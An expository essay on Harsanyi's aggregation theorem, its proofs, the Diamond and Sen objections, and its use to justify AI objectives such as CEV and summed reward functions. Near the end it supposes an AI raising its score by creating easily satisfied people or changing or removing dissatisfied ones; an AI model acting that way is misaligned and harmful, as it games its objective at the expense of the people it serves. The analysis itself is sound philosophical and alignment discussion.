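# Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem and its use in AI alignment arguments

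## What the theorem assumes and why a weighted sum follows

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics and ethics about how a group should rank risky options when its members disagree. It assumes that each member ranks risky options by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Given these premises, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Economists and philosophers have mostly discussed the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. But the mathematics also applies to other cases where one agent acts for several others. In *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, Hänni (2023) gives as possible examples the EU acting for its member states and an AI agent acting for a collection of humans.

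John Harsanyi was a Hungarian-born economist who shared the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for his work on game theory. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he tried to build a measure of social welfare from the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in the 1940s. This was unusual because the classic works on social welfare gave uncertainty no role, as Mongin and Pivato point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that one should add up people's well-being.

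The 1955 paper also contains a separate argument, in which an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, with that member's preferences, and so ranks social arrangements by average utility. The aggregation theorem does not require anyone to imagine being someone else. Harsanyi later called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994, *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*).

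### The premises

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, sun and rain are equally likely, so leaving your umbrella at home is a lottery with equal chances of getting wet and staying dry, while taking it means staying dry for certain. The philosopher John Broome notes that Harsanyi's proof assumes that the probabilities are objective and that everyone knows them.

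The expected-utility axioms are four conditions on how a person ranks lotteries. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who ranks bananas at least as high as strawberries, and strawberries at least as high as coconuts, also ranks bananas at least as high as coconuts. Continuity means that if they rank strawberries between the other two, some gamble between a banana and a coconut is exactly as good to them as a strawberry for certain. Independence, the most important of the four, means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one a person prefers. For example, someone who prefers a strawberry to an apple also prefers a coin flip between a strawberry and a coconut to a coin flip between an apple and a coconut.

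Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries as if by expected utility, where utility is a number assigned to each outcome. A person's choices determine these numbers, up to a choice of scale. Suppose a banana has utility 1 for Ann and a coconut has utility 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a coin flip between the other two fruits, a strawberry has utility 0.5 for her. If she is instead indifferent between a strawberry and a 10% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, it has utility 0.1. The 0 and 1 are conventional. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change her ranking, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which days are warmer. This procedure doesn't compare Ann's utilities with anyone else's, and whether they measure her well-being is a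 separate question.

The Pareto conditions connect the members' rankings to the social preference, which is the ranking by a government, a moral observer or whoever else decides for the group. Suppose some friends are choosing between a Thai and an Indian restaurant. Under Pareto indifference, if every friend is indifferent between the two, so is the group. Under weak Pareto, if every friend strictly prefers the Thai place, so does the group. Under strong Pareto, the group strictly prefers the Thai place if at least one friend does and nobody prefers the Indian one. All three conditions apply to lotteries, so they concern what people prefer before they know how things will turn out. They express a kind of individualism because they exclude what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values."

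The theorem uses only Pareto indifference; Harsanyi suggested a strong version in a footnote. Let U1, ..., Un be the utilities of n people and W the utility that represents the social preference. If all these rankings satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and Pareto indifference holds, then there are fixed numbers w1, ..., wn and b such that, for every lottery,

W = w1·U1 + ... + wn·Un + b.

### The proof

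In a society of two people, Ann and Bob, every lottery gives each person an expected utility, and so yields a pair of numbers. If two lotteries yield the same pair, Ann and Bob are each indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference society is too. W therefore depends only on the pair. For instance, the correlation between Ann's luck and Bob's can affect W only if it affects somebody's utility.

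The weighted sum then follows from the expected-utility axioms. If society flips a fair coin between two lotteries, Ann's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the same goes for Bob, so the list for the coin flip is the midpoint of the two lists. W is also an expected utility, so its value for the coin flip is the midpoint of its values for the two lotteries. The same holds for mixtures in any other proportion. W therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line from one list to another, and any function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant. The short proof by d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, relies on this fact.

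Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the argument with fruit, which makes it easier to see where the weights come from. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. W is set to 0 when both get a coconut. Its value is w1 when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and w2 when Ann gets a coconut and Bob a banana. The problem is to find W when Ann gets an apple, which has utility a for her, and Bob gets a strawberry, which has utility s for him.

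Suppose a fair coin gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry on heads, and gives both of them coconuts on tails. A second fair coin gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry on tails. Either coin gives Ann a half chance of an apple and Bob a half chance of a strawberry, so both people are indifferent between the coins, and society must be too. An apple is as good for Ann as a chance a of a banana and otherwise a coconut, so giving her the apple while Bob has a coconut is worth a·w1 to society. Similarly, giving Bob the strawberry while Ann has a coconut is worth s·w2. The second coin is therefore worth half of a·w1 plus half of s·w2. The first is worth half the value of Ann having her apple and Bob his strawberry. Since the two coins are worth the same, that outcome is worth a·w1 + s·w2.

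This derivation relies on being able to give Ann a banana while Bob's fruit stays the same. Harsanyi's original proof tacitly made a similar assumption, that for each person there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Economists now call this assumption independent prospects. It fails for two housemates who share a thermostat and like exactly the same temperatures. D'Aspremont and Mongin credit Domotor (1979) and Border (1981) with showing that the theorem holds without it. Border's *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) gives a simple geometric proof.

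Hänni's short proof for a finite number of outcomes also does without the assumption. Write each person's utility, and society's, as a row of numbers with one number for each outcome. Suppose society's row is not a weighted sum of the people's rows plus a constant. Then part of it is left over, at right angles to every person's row and to the constant row (1, 1, ..., 1). Start from the lottery that gives every outcome the same probability, and shift the probabilities slightly in the direction of the leftover part. Because the shift is at right angles to the constant row and to every person's row, the probabilities still add up to one and no person's expected utility changes. Society's expected utility does change, in proportion to the squared length of the leftover part. Everyone is therefore indifferent to the shift but society is not, which contradicts Pareto indifference, so society's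 row must be a weighted sum of the people's rows plus a constant.

### What goes wrong if society multiplies

Suppose Ann and Bob have utilities (1, 0) in outcome X, (0, 1) in outcome Y and (0.45, 0.45) in outcome Z. A planner who dislikes inequality might score each outcome by the product of the two utilities and rank lotteries by the expected product. X and Y then score 0, and Z scores 0.2025. A coin flip between X and Y also scores 0, because both of its possible outcomes do. The planner therefore prefers Z to the flip, even though Ann and Bob both prefer the flip, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0.45 in Z.

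The planner's ranking satisfies the expected-utility axioms because it is based on an expectation, but it violates Pareto indifference. If a fourth outcome gives Ann and Bob a utility of 0.5 each for certain, both are indifferent between that outcome and the flip, but the planner scores it at 0.25 and the flip at 0.

The planner could instead multiply the expected utilities. The flip then scores 0.25 and beats Z, as Ann and Bob would like. But this rule violates independence. The planner is indifferent between X and Y, which both score 0, so a coin flip between them should be no better than either, yet it scores 0.25. Whether a planner should accept independence in a case like this is disputed. Anyone who accepts both independence and Pareto indifference must use a weighted sum. Any weighted sum with nonnegative weights that are not both zero puts the flip above Z, because it multiplies the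 same total weight by 0.5 for the flip and by 0.45 for Z.

Few real planners respect unanimity exactly, so it matters how sensitive the theorem is to small violations. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, relaxes Pareto indifference so that when everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society's utilities for them may differ by up to ε. He proves that this condition holds if and only if W is within ε/2 of some weighted sum plus a constant at every lottery. A similar result holds with non-negative weights if, when everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, society's utility for the first may be lower by at most ε.

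The expected product illustrates the bound. Let the outcomes include every pair of utilities between 0 and 1. Ann and Bob each expect 0.5 from a coin flip between (1, 1) and (0, 0) and 0.5 from the flip between X and Y, but the expected product is 0.5 for the first flip and 0 for the second. No larger lapse is possible here, so ε is 0.5 and some weighted sum must come within 0.25 of the product, which is a loose fit on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of Ann's utility plus half of Bob's, minus 0.25, is one such sum. A planner whose lapses never exceed 0.02 would stay within 0.01 of a weighted sum, although the two could still rank nearly equal options differently.

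### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference alone does not guarantee that the weights are positive. For example, the ranking given by W = −U1 − U2 is indifferent whenever Ann and Bob both are, so it meets every premise of the theorem, but it puts whatever is worst for both of them at the top.

Weak Pareto rules this out so long as Ann and Bob agree about something, but it allows weights of zero. If W = U1, Ann is a dictator, and weak Pareto still holds because Ann strictly prefers whatever both people strictly prefer. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, show that weak Pareto yields non-negative weights, not all of them zero, provided that, for at least one pair of lotteries, everyone strictly prefers the same one. The condition is needed because if Bob is indifferent between all lotteries, there is nothing that both people strictly prefer. Weak Pareto then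 places no constraint on society's ranking, which could be the exact reverse of Ann's, with a weight of −1 on her utility.

Strong Pareto, added to Pareto indifference, makes every weight positive. Pivato sets this out in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, along with the intermediate result that the weights are non-negative if society must rank one option at least as high as another whenever everyone does. A positive weight can still be tiny. If Ann's and Bob's utilities are both on a scale from 0 to 1, a weight of one millionth for Bob satisfies strong Pareto, but it guarantees him very little beyond deciding matters when Ann is indifferent.

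### Whose interests count for how much

The size of a weight is meaningful only relative to the chosen units of utility. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a weight of 1. If we multiply Ann's utility by ten, which doesn't change her preferences, and divide her weight by ten, her term in the sum is 0.1 × 10·U1 = U1. W therefore has the same value as before for every lottery, and Ann is treated the same with a weight of 0.1 as she was with a weight of 1.

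If the planner rescales Ann's utility but keeps both weights at 1, the ranking changes. X and Y used to tie at 1, with Z at 0.9. Now X scores 10, Z scores 4.95 and Y scores 1, though Ann's and Bob's preferences have not changed. The instruction to "add up everyone's utility equally" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the utility scales. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also use the freedom to rescale, but to remove the weights: one can always choose utility scales that absorb them, so that the social preference becomes a plain sum. A social preference that favors sacrificing Bob for the slightest benefit to Ann can therefore be written as an unweighted sum, just like one that treats them alike.

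Sometimes the weights are not unique even after the units are fixed. If Ann and Bob have identical utilities, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same W as weights of 0.9 and 0.1, or even 2 and −1. Harsanyi's proof turned out not to need the assumption of independent prospects, but in Pivato's statement of the theorem that assumption makes the weights unique up to a common factor.

The theorem takes one set of preferences as given, and Mongin stresses that the weights may therefore depend on those preferences. If Ann comes to like apples more, the premises allow society to give her a new weight at the same time. Classical utilitarians wanted equal weights, settled in advance. D'Aspremont and Mongin obtain them by adding strong Pareto and an anonymity condition, under which society is indifferent when people swap utility numbers, so that (1, 0) is as good as (0, 1). But this condition only makes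 sense if one unit of Ann's utility can already be compared with one unit of Bob's.

A well-known way around this is to put everyone on a common scale by rule, giving each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, and then add up the results. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from Harsanyi's theorem and work out which further axioms lead to this rule. They keep the expected-utility axioms and strong Pareto, and require that the social ranking stay the same when people exchange preferences. They then consider two conditions from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (distinct from the independence axiom) requires that the social ranking of the options on the menu depend only on people's preferences among those options. Menu independence requires that taking an option off the menu not change the ranking of the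 rest.

No rule satisfies all of these conditions, so Peitler and Schlag weaken one of Arrow's two conditions. The weakened versions apply only to "comparable" options, meaning those for which each person is indifferent between the option and some lottery over the others. If they weaken menu independence, the only rule left is the 0-to-1 sum, with each person's worst option on the menu set to 0 and best set to 1. If they weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives instead, 0 and 1 are set by each person's worst and best of all possible options, on the menu or not. Both results assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people.

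The choice between the two can decide whether a child lives, as in an example that Peitler and Schlag borrow from Pearce (2021). Under option x, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the menu contains only these two options and the scale comes from the menu, each of the four children has 1 for x and 0 for y, the fifth has the reverse, and x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes, for each of the four, a possible outcome in which that child dies, one toy is a tiny fraction of each child's range, and y wins by nearly 5 to 4. Peitler and Schlag use the case to argue that options outside the menu can be relevant. It also means that whoever decides which outcomes count as possible helps set the weights.

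## Diamond's and Sen's objections

Even when everyone has equal weight, a weighted sum gives no value to a fair procedure in itself. The economist Peter Diamond showed this with an example in 1967. Suppose a government has one indivisible dose of a medicine, and Ann and Bob need it equally. It can give the dose to Ann or toss a coin. Whoever gets the dose has a utility of 1, and the other person has 0. The sum is 1 whoever gets the dose, so the expected sum for the toss is also 1, and society must be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the dose to Ann. Diamond objected that only the toss gives Bob a "fair shake" (quoted in Mongin and Pivato).

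Courts have shared this intuition. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, because this was the fairest method and guarded against partiality and oppression. A weighted sum can account for the concern about partiality, since a lottery that prevents corruption leads to better outcomes, but not for the view that drawing lots is fairer even when nobody is corrupt.

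Ranking a coin toss above both of its possible results violates independence. Call X the outcome in which Ann gets the dose and Y the outcome in which Bob does. Ann and Bob count equally, so society is indifferent between X and Y. Now mix each outcome with X in equal proportions. Mixing X with X gives X, and mixing Y with X gives the coin toss. By independence, society must then be indifferent between X and the toss. If society instead slightly prefers X to Y, independence puts the toss below X and above Y.

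Diamond was willing to accept independence for a person's own choices, but not for society's. He therefore disputed only the premise that the social preference satisfies the expected-utility axioms, not Ann's and Bob's utilities.

### Rules that favor the toss

Without that premise, a planner can rank lotteries by the product of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. In the earlier example, the product is 0.25 for the toss and 0 for giving the dose to Ann. This rule respects unanimity because the product depends only on the two expected utilities, staying the same when both people are indifferent and rising when both expect more. It also rises when only Ann expects more, unless Bob's expected utility is exactly zero. The planner can avoid this exception by setting each person's zero below anything on offer. The choice of zeros can affect the ranking, but the choice of units cannot, whereas a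 ranking by the sum can depend on the units but not on the zeros.

The product is one member of a family that Epstein and Segal derive from axioms. They keep strong Pareto and continuity, and they assume that individuals satisfy all of the expected-utility axioms. They replace independence for society with two conditions, both of which apply when society is indifferent between two lotteries. First, society must also be indifferent between a mixture that gives the first lottery a one-third chance and the second a two-thirds chance, and a mixture with those chances reversed. Second, if some people prefer one lottery and others prefer the other, society must strictly prefer a fair coin toss between the two to either one.

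They prove that the social preference must then follow a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, meaning one built from squares and products as well as the utilities themselves. For two people who count equally, an example is

W = λ(U1² + U2²) + 2·U1·U2,

where the utilities are positive and λ is at least 0 but less than 1. At λ = 0 this ranks lotteries by the product. As λ approaches 1 it approaches the square of U1 + U2, which ranks them exactly as Harsanyi's sum does. With λ = 0.5, giving the dose to Ann scores 0.5 and tossing the coin scores 0.75. A single number thus sets how much the planner cares about unequal expectations.

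Equalizing people's chances, as these rules do, can conflict with equalizing their outcomes. Mongin and Pivato borrow an example from Adler and Sanchirico (2006). Under one policy, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1 for certain. Under another, a coin toss decides which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The product of expected utilities is 3 for the first policy and 4 for the second, so a planner who maximizes this product chooses the coin toss, even though it is certain to leave one person with 0. Adler and Sanchirico would rather have policymakers attend to "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". But a planner who judges only by final outcomes has no reason to prefer the toss in Diamond's case, because somebody goes without the dose either way.

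### Whether to toss again

Suppose the planner tosses the coin and Ann wins. If the planner applies the product rule afresh, giving Ann the dose scores 0 and a second toss scores 0.25, so the planner tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so the planner never hands over the dose.

Epstein and Segal reply that Ann and Bob no longer have equal claims once Bob has had his chance. In their theory, the planner averages each remaining option with what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. If Ann gets the dose as planned, both averages are 0.5 and their product is 0.25. If the planner tosses again, Ann's average falls to 0.25 and Bob's rises to 0.75, which lowers the product to 0.1875, so the planner keeps to the first result.

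The same problem arises when there is no second coin. Epstein and Segal imagine two people who must share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. The health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. The best plan under the product rule is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. If Ann wins the health, following the plan gives her 12 and Bob 2, for a product of 24, while giving Bob all the money gives her 10 and him 3, for a product of 30. A planner who starts afresh after the toss therefore breaks the promise to divide the money. A planner who still averages each person's utility over both outcomes of the toss keeps it, because the original plan then has a product of 49, compared with 45 for giving Bob all the money when Ann wins.

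This solution requires the planner to consider possibilities that no longer exist. Two governments with the same medicine and the same patients may have to act differently because one tossed a coin yesterday. Critics who think only the remaining options should matter will find this irrational. Epstein and Segal see it as respect for the process, and add that a planner who ignored its own lotteries would lose all credibility. A planner who maximizes a weighted sum avoids the issue, since the branch that didn't happen adds the same amount to every remaining option.

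### Replies to Diamond

In a 1975 paper subtitled "Do Welfare Economists Have a Special Exemption from Bayesian Rationality?", Harsanyi replied that the expected-utility axioms, which he called Bayesian rationality, apply to society just as they do to individuals. He also argued that anyone who finds the sum of utilities insufficiently egalitarian should give up the theorem's individualist premise, the Pareto condition, instead of the rationality axioms. Sen replied that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is a test of whether the axioms are rational for society. The product rule also shows that an egalitarian need not give up Pareto.

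Harsanyi also had an argument that doesn't rely on the axioms. Even if lotteries did make things fairer, he wrote, people have already been through one, because accidents of birth and personal history have distributed talents and needs at random. He asked why a government's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If it were, he suggested, we might have to reallocate people's genes at random.

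Epstein and Segal agree that reallocating genes would be pointless, but for a different reason. If nature's lottery counts as having given everyone a fair chance, a second lottery is as unnecessary as a second toss of the coin. However, their theory does not determine the point from which chances count. Suppose the army must draft one of two people who differ only in eye color. Always drafting the green-eyed person is fair if judged from before birth, when nobody knows their own eye color. Harsanyi's reply implies that this rule is no worse than drawing lots, and the same would go for rules based on more objectionable traits.

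Epstein and Segal also turn the argument against Harsanyi. In their example, organ transplants are free and riskless, and whenever someone's organ fails, the government can force that person to swap with someone picked at random. One person has a failed organ either way, so the equal-weight sum of utilities is the same with or without the swap. Under their theory, the forced swap makes things worse if the original illness counts as a fair lottery.

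Broome's proposal keeps independence by counting unfairness as part of the outcome. Being passed over without a toss is then worse for Bob than losing a toss. If it lowers his utility from 0 to −0.2, giving Ann the dose directly yields a total of 0.8. The toss yields 1, so it has the higher total. Preferring the toss no longer violates independence, because the toss and the direct gifts lead to different outcomes.

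One problem with this proposal is that independence now constrains very little unless something limits which features of a procedure can count as part of an outcome. Any apparent violation could be explained away by describing the outcomes more finely. A more technical problem is that the theorem requires society to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one in which a prize is that Ann gets the dose without any lottery having taken place. Such a lottery makes little sense. The proposal also needs the unfairness to be bad for Bob. If the unfairness is bad but worse for nobody, it cannot enter the sum through anyone's utility, and Pareto indifference fails instead of independence.

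One could also put the concern into people's own preferences. Mongin and Pivato mention work by Karni and Safra (2002), who give each individual a moral preference for fair procedures alongside a personal one. A simpler option is to drop the assumption that individuals satisfy the expected-utility axioms. If a half chance of the dose were worth 0.6 to each person, the toss would be worth 1.2 in total, and a plain sum would favor it. But then Harsanyi's premise about individuals would be false, and his proof would no longer support the sum. The verdict would also depend on how people feel about chances. If a half chance were worth only 0.4 to each person, the sum would favor giving the dose to Ann outright.

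### What the utilities measure

Epstein and Segal's theory uses the same kind of utility as Harsanyi's. Mongin and Pivato note that both are therefore open to an objection that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pressed from the 1970s on. Sen accepted Harsanyi's theorem as mathematics but denied that it was an argument for utilitarianism, because utilitarians want to add up well-being, whereas the theorem adds up numbers that represent choices under risk.

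Suppose Ann would rather flip a coin for $1,000 or nothing than take $500 for certain. Then the gap between her utilities for $1,000 and $500 is larger than the gap between her utilities for $500 and nothing. These utilities come from her choices between lotteries, so as it stands the comparison only restates that she would take the gamble. It is easy to mistake it for a fact about how much the money would improve her life.

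Suppose instead that well-being can be measured in some other way, and that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Ann would then be indifferent between a well-being of 4 for certain and a coin flip between 16 and 0, since √4 = 2 is the average of √16 = 4 and √0 = 0. Compare an outcome in which Ann and Bob both have a well-being of 5 with one in which Ann has 16 and Bob has 0. With equal weights, the theorem's sum is √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 for the equal outcome and 4 for the unequal one, so the equal outcome ranks higher. A classical utilitarian adds up well-being itself, which totals 10 in the equal outcome and 16 in the unequal one, and so prefers the unequal outcome.

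In this case the premises count against classical utilitarianism. Both people would prefer 5 each for certain to a coin flip that gives one of them 16 and the other 0, because the flip gives each an expected utility of 2, compared with 2.24 for the certain 5. A planner who maximizes expected total well-being would still choose the flip, overriding their unanimous preference.

The economist John Weymark defended Sen in 1991. He added that expected utility is a convenient way to represent a ranking of lotteries, but any increasing function of it represents the same ranking. If Ann's and Bob's utilities are replaced by their squares, the theorem's sum becomes a sum of square roots, but the social preference does not change. Weymark concluded that whether the formula is linear has no ethical significance. The same ranking can be described as utilitarian, using the original utilities, or as giving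 priority to people with less well-being, using the squared ones.

Harsanyi replied in 1977 that if society should always maximize a weighted sum of utilities, then refusing to call those utilities welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This does not answer Sen's question of why the sum should count as a sum of well-being. According to the forum post *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, Harsanyi identified welfare with the satisfaction of ideally rational preferences, a view that Broome later criticized. Even if Harsanyi was right, his view determines only which of two lives is better for a person, and a sum also requires knowing how much better it is.

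Mongin and Pivato point out that Sen's argument shows only that the axioms do not guarantee that utility measures well-being. Some critics have concluded that utility does not measure well-being, but that claim needs its own evidence. The square-root example describes a possibility and does not show that real people are like that.

### Two attempts to close the gap

The most direct repair, which Mongin adopted in 2002, is to add an axiom linking people's choices under risk to the strength of their preferences. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) concede that this comes too close to assuming the conclusion, and they offer an indirect argument instead. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. They assume that each person's well-being and utility put these outcomes in the same order, but not that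 the differences between outcomes are the same size on both measures. Their crucial assumption is that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference.

Harsanyi's theorem implies that the extended ranking orders outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities. When outcomes involve no risk, it also orders them by a sum of well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that two such sums can produce the same ranking only if each person's utility is a positive multiple of their well-being plus a constant. The proof assumes that well-being varies continuously and that people's levels of it vary with enough independence from one another. Anyone who meets Harsanyi's premises, utilitarian or not, must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

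The square-root example shows how much the result depends on the crucial assumption. Total well-being is 16 whether Ann has all of it, Bob has all of it, or each has 8. For a weighted sum of utilities to treat the first two outcomes as equal, the weights must be equal. But then the outcome where each has 8 scores 5.66 and the others score 4, so no suitable extension exists. A utilitarian who thinks people really are like this must reject either the expected-utility axioms for society or Pareto indifference under risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin do not know of any utilitarian who would defend rejecting their assumption. Their result therefore has force against utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's premises, but it doesn't show that Sen's example is impossible.

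Broome questions whether there is a definite quantity of good that utility could fail to measure. In a 2008 essay he doubts that we have "a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative", as opposed to a concept of one thing being better than another. Greaves develops this into a defence of Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, where she compares well-being to the size of cubic packages. We can all tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. In her view, "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. Harsanyi chose one way of making it precise, and on that reading his theorem supports a weighted form of utilitarianism.

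If Greaves is right, the numbers in the square-root example are misleading. Ann is indifferent between 4 for certain and a coin flip between 16 and 0, so on Harsanyi's scale the step from 0 to 4 improves her life exactly as much as the step from 4 to 16. Anyone who labels the levels 0, 4 and 16 is using a different scale and has to explain what it measures. Greaves considers some candidates, such as the number of distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or whatever quantity in the brain turns out to determine happiness. Either might exist, but there is no particular reason to expect it to track how much a change matters to someone. There is more reason to expect utility to do so, because it comes from judgments about which risks are worth taking for which gains.

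Greaves also rejects Fleurbaey and Mongin's approach. They introduce well-being as a separate quantity and then prove that it matches utility. She argues that if "well-being" has no definite meaning apart from utility, the extra symbols are uninterpreted mathematics. Her own defence needs "well-being" to be indeterminate in a way that makes Harsanyi's scale one of its acceptable meanings, and she argues for this tentatively. Someone who is confident, as Sen was, that introspection reveals the size of a gain in well-being can still ask whether utility matches that size.

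## How the theorem is used to justify AI objectives

AI developers often need to combine several people's preferences, or several reward signals, into a single objective. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) observes that the technical argument for aggregating preferences usually appeals to Harsanyi's theorem. Whether the theorem supports that argument depends on what is being aggregated and which of the theorem's premises hold for it.

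### One AI for everyone

Alex Mennen makes the most direct argument in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Mennen starts from three axioms:

1. Every person satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and so does the AI.
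2. If every person prefers A to B, the AI prefers A to B.
3. There is at least one pair of options for which every person prefers the same one.

It follows that the AI maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. Mennen tells readers who dislike adding up utilities that they had "better learn to like it", because any other AI might choose something worse for everyone.

The second axiom is weak Pareto, whereas Harsanyi used Pareto indifference, so Mennen derives Pareto indifference from weak Pareto. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the AI prefers B. By the third axiom, there are options C and D such that everyone prefers C to D. Everyone therefore prefers a mixture of A with a small chance of C to a mixture of B with the same chance of D, so the AI must too. But if the chance is small enough, continuity implies that the AI still prefers the mixture that is mostly B.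 This contradiction means the AI cannot prefer B to A, and by the same reasoning it cannot prefer A to B.

The proof is sound, but "any other AI" is too broad. An AI that ranks lotteries by the product of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities never chooses what both of them reject, but it breaks independence and so violates the first axiom. Mennen's axioms rule out an AI that satisfies the expected-utility axioms but maximizes the expectation of something other than a weighted sum. Mennen defends the first axiom by saying that people widely agree that any rational agent must satisfy it. Diamond denied that society must satisfy it, and replacing society with an AI doesn't answer his objection.

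Mennen also argues that equality is good only because people are risk averse, which their utilities already reflect. This is a reasonable account of money, because adding up utilities favors an equal division if each extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. But someone may also want utility itself to be more equal, or want everyone to have a fair chance, and a sum of utilities gives no weight to either. Mennen warns that an AI with an extra term for equality might make a choice that humanity unanimously opposes. How bad that choice could be depends on the size of the term. If the term adds or subtracts at most 0.01, the AI can override a unanimous preference only when the two options' weighted sums of utilities differ by less than 0.02.

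The same axioms permit an AI that serves only Ann, since weak Pareto allows everyone else's weight to be zero. Even strong Pareto would require only that everyone else get some positive weight, however small. A dictator could therefore cite the theorem to justify a personal AI as correctly as a parliament could cite it to justify one that weighs all citizens equally. Mennen suggests putting everyone's utilities on a common scale before adding them, but this is a separate proposal, since the theorem doesn't determine the scales or the weights.

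The axioms also don't take into account what people would have without the AI. Suppose Ann and Bob want the same resources for incompatible projects, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. Both would do better with an AI that gives each project a 50% chance. But if success is worth 1 and failure 0 to each of them, and Ann's weight is even slightly larger than Bob's, an AI that maximizes the weighted sum will always choose Ann's project. Bob would be worse off than if they fought, so he has a good reason not to help build this AI, even though it satisfies all three axioms.

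Finally, Mennen assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, such as the people alive now. If the AI counted the preferences of whoever existed later, it could raise its score by creating people who are easy to satisfy, or by changing or removing those who are not.

### Adding up rewards

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an agent a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. The agent then learns a policy, or rule for how to act, that earns as much expected reward as possible. A designer with two reward functions can add them.

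Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, connect this method to Harsanyi's theorem. They read the theorem as suggesting that, if the utility functions are correct, maximizing a fixed weighted sum of them leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. But they use adding only as a baseline and argue for other methods. Their reward functions are two guesses about what one person wants, based on different evidence, so when the guesses conflict, at least one is wrong.

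In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a digital assistant has to book a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours and $9 for one hour. Alice said she wants the shortest flight, so one reward function subtracts 9 points per hour and 1 per dollar. In the past she usually chose cheap flights, so the other subtracts 9 points per dollar and 1 per hour. Adding the two functions gives one that subtracts 10 points per hour and 10 per dollar, and the $2 flight scores best on it, at −70. If Alice meant what she said, this is a poor choice, because it scores −47 on the first reward function, while the one-hour flight scores −18. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the assistant stay uncertain and ask her.

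There is little reason to accept Pareto indifference in such a case. It is plausible for Ann and Bob because they are two people with their own interests, but an agent that ignores a mistaken guess about Alice wrongs nobody.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a closer counterpart to Harsanyi's theorem. They begin with several reward functions and a goal that ranks policies by how well they do on each one. For example, a maximin goal ranks policies by their lowest expected total reward across these functions. In their setting, rewards depend only on the current state and action. They ask when a single reward function can rank all policies in the same way as the goal. They prove that such a function exists only if some weighted sum of the original reward functions also produces that ranking.

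The two theorems have similar premises. The goal depends only on expected total rewards, just as Pareto indifference makes the social preference depend only on people's expected utilities. An agent with a single reward function maximizes an expectation, as a society that satisfies the expected-utility axioms does. Skalse and Abate still needed a new proof because an agent may have infinitely many possible histories and its policies cannot produce every lottery over them, conditions under which Harsanyi's theorem does not hold in general.

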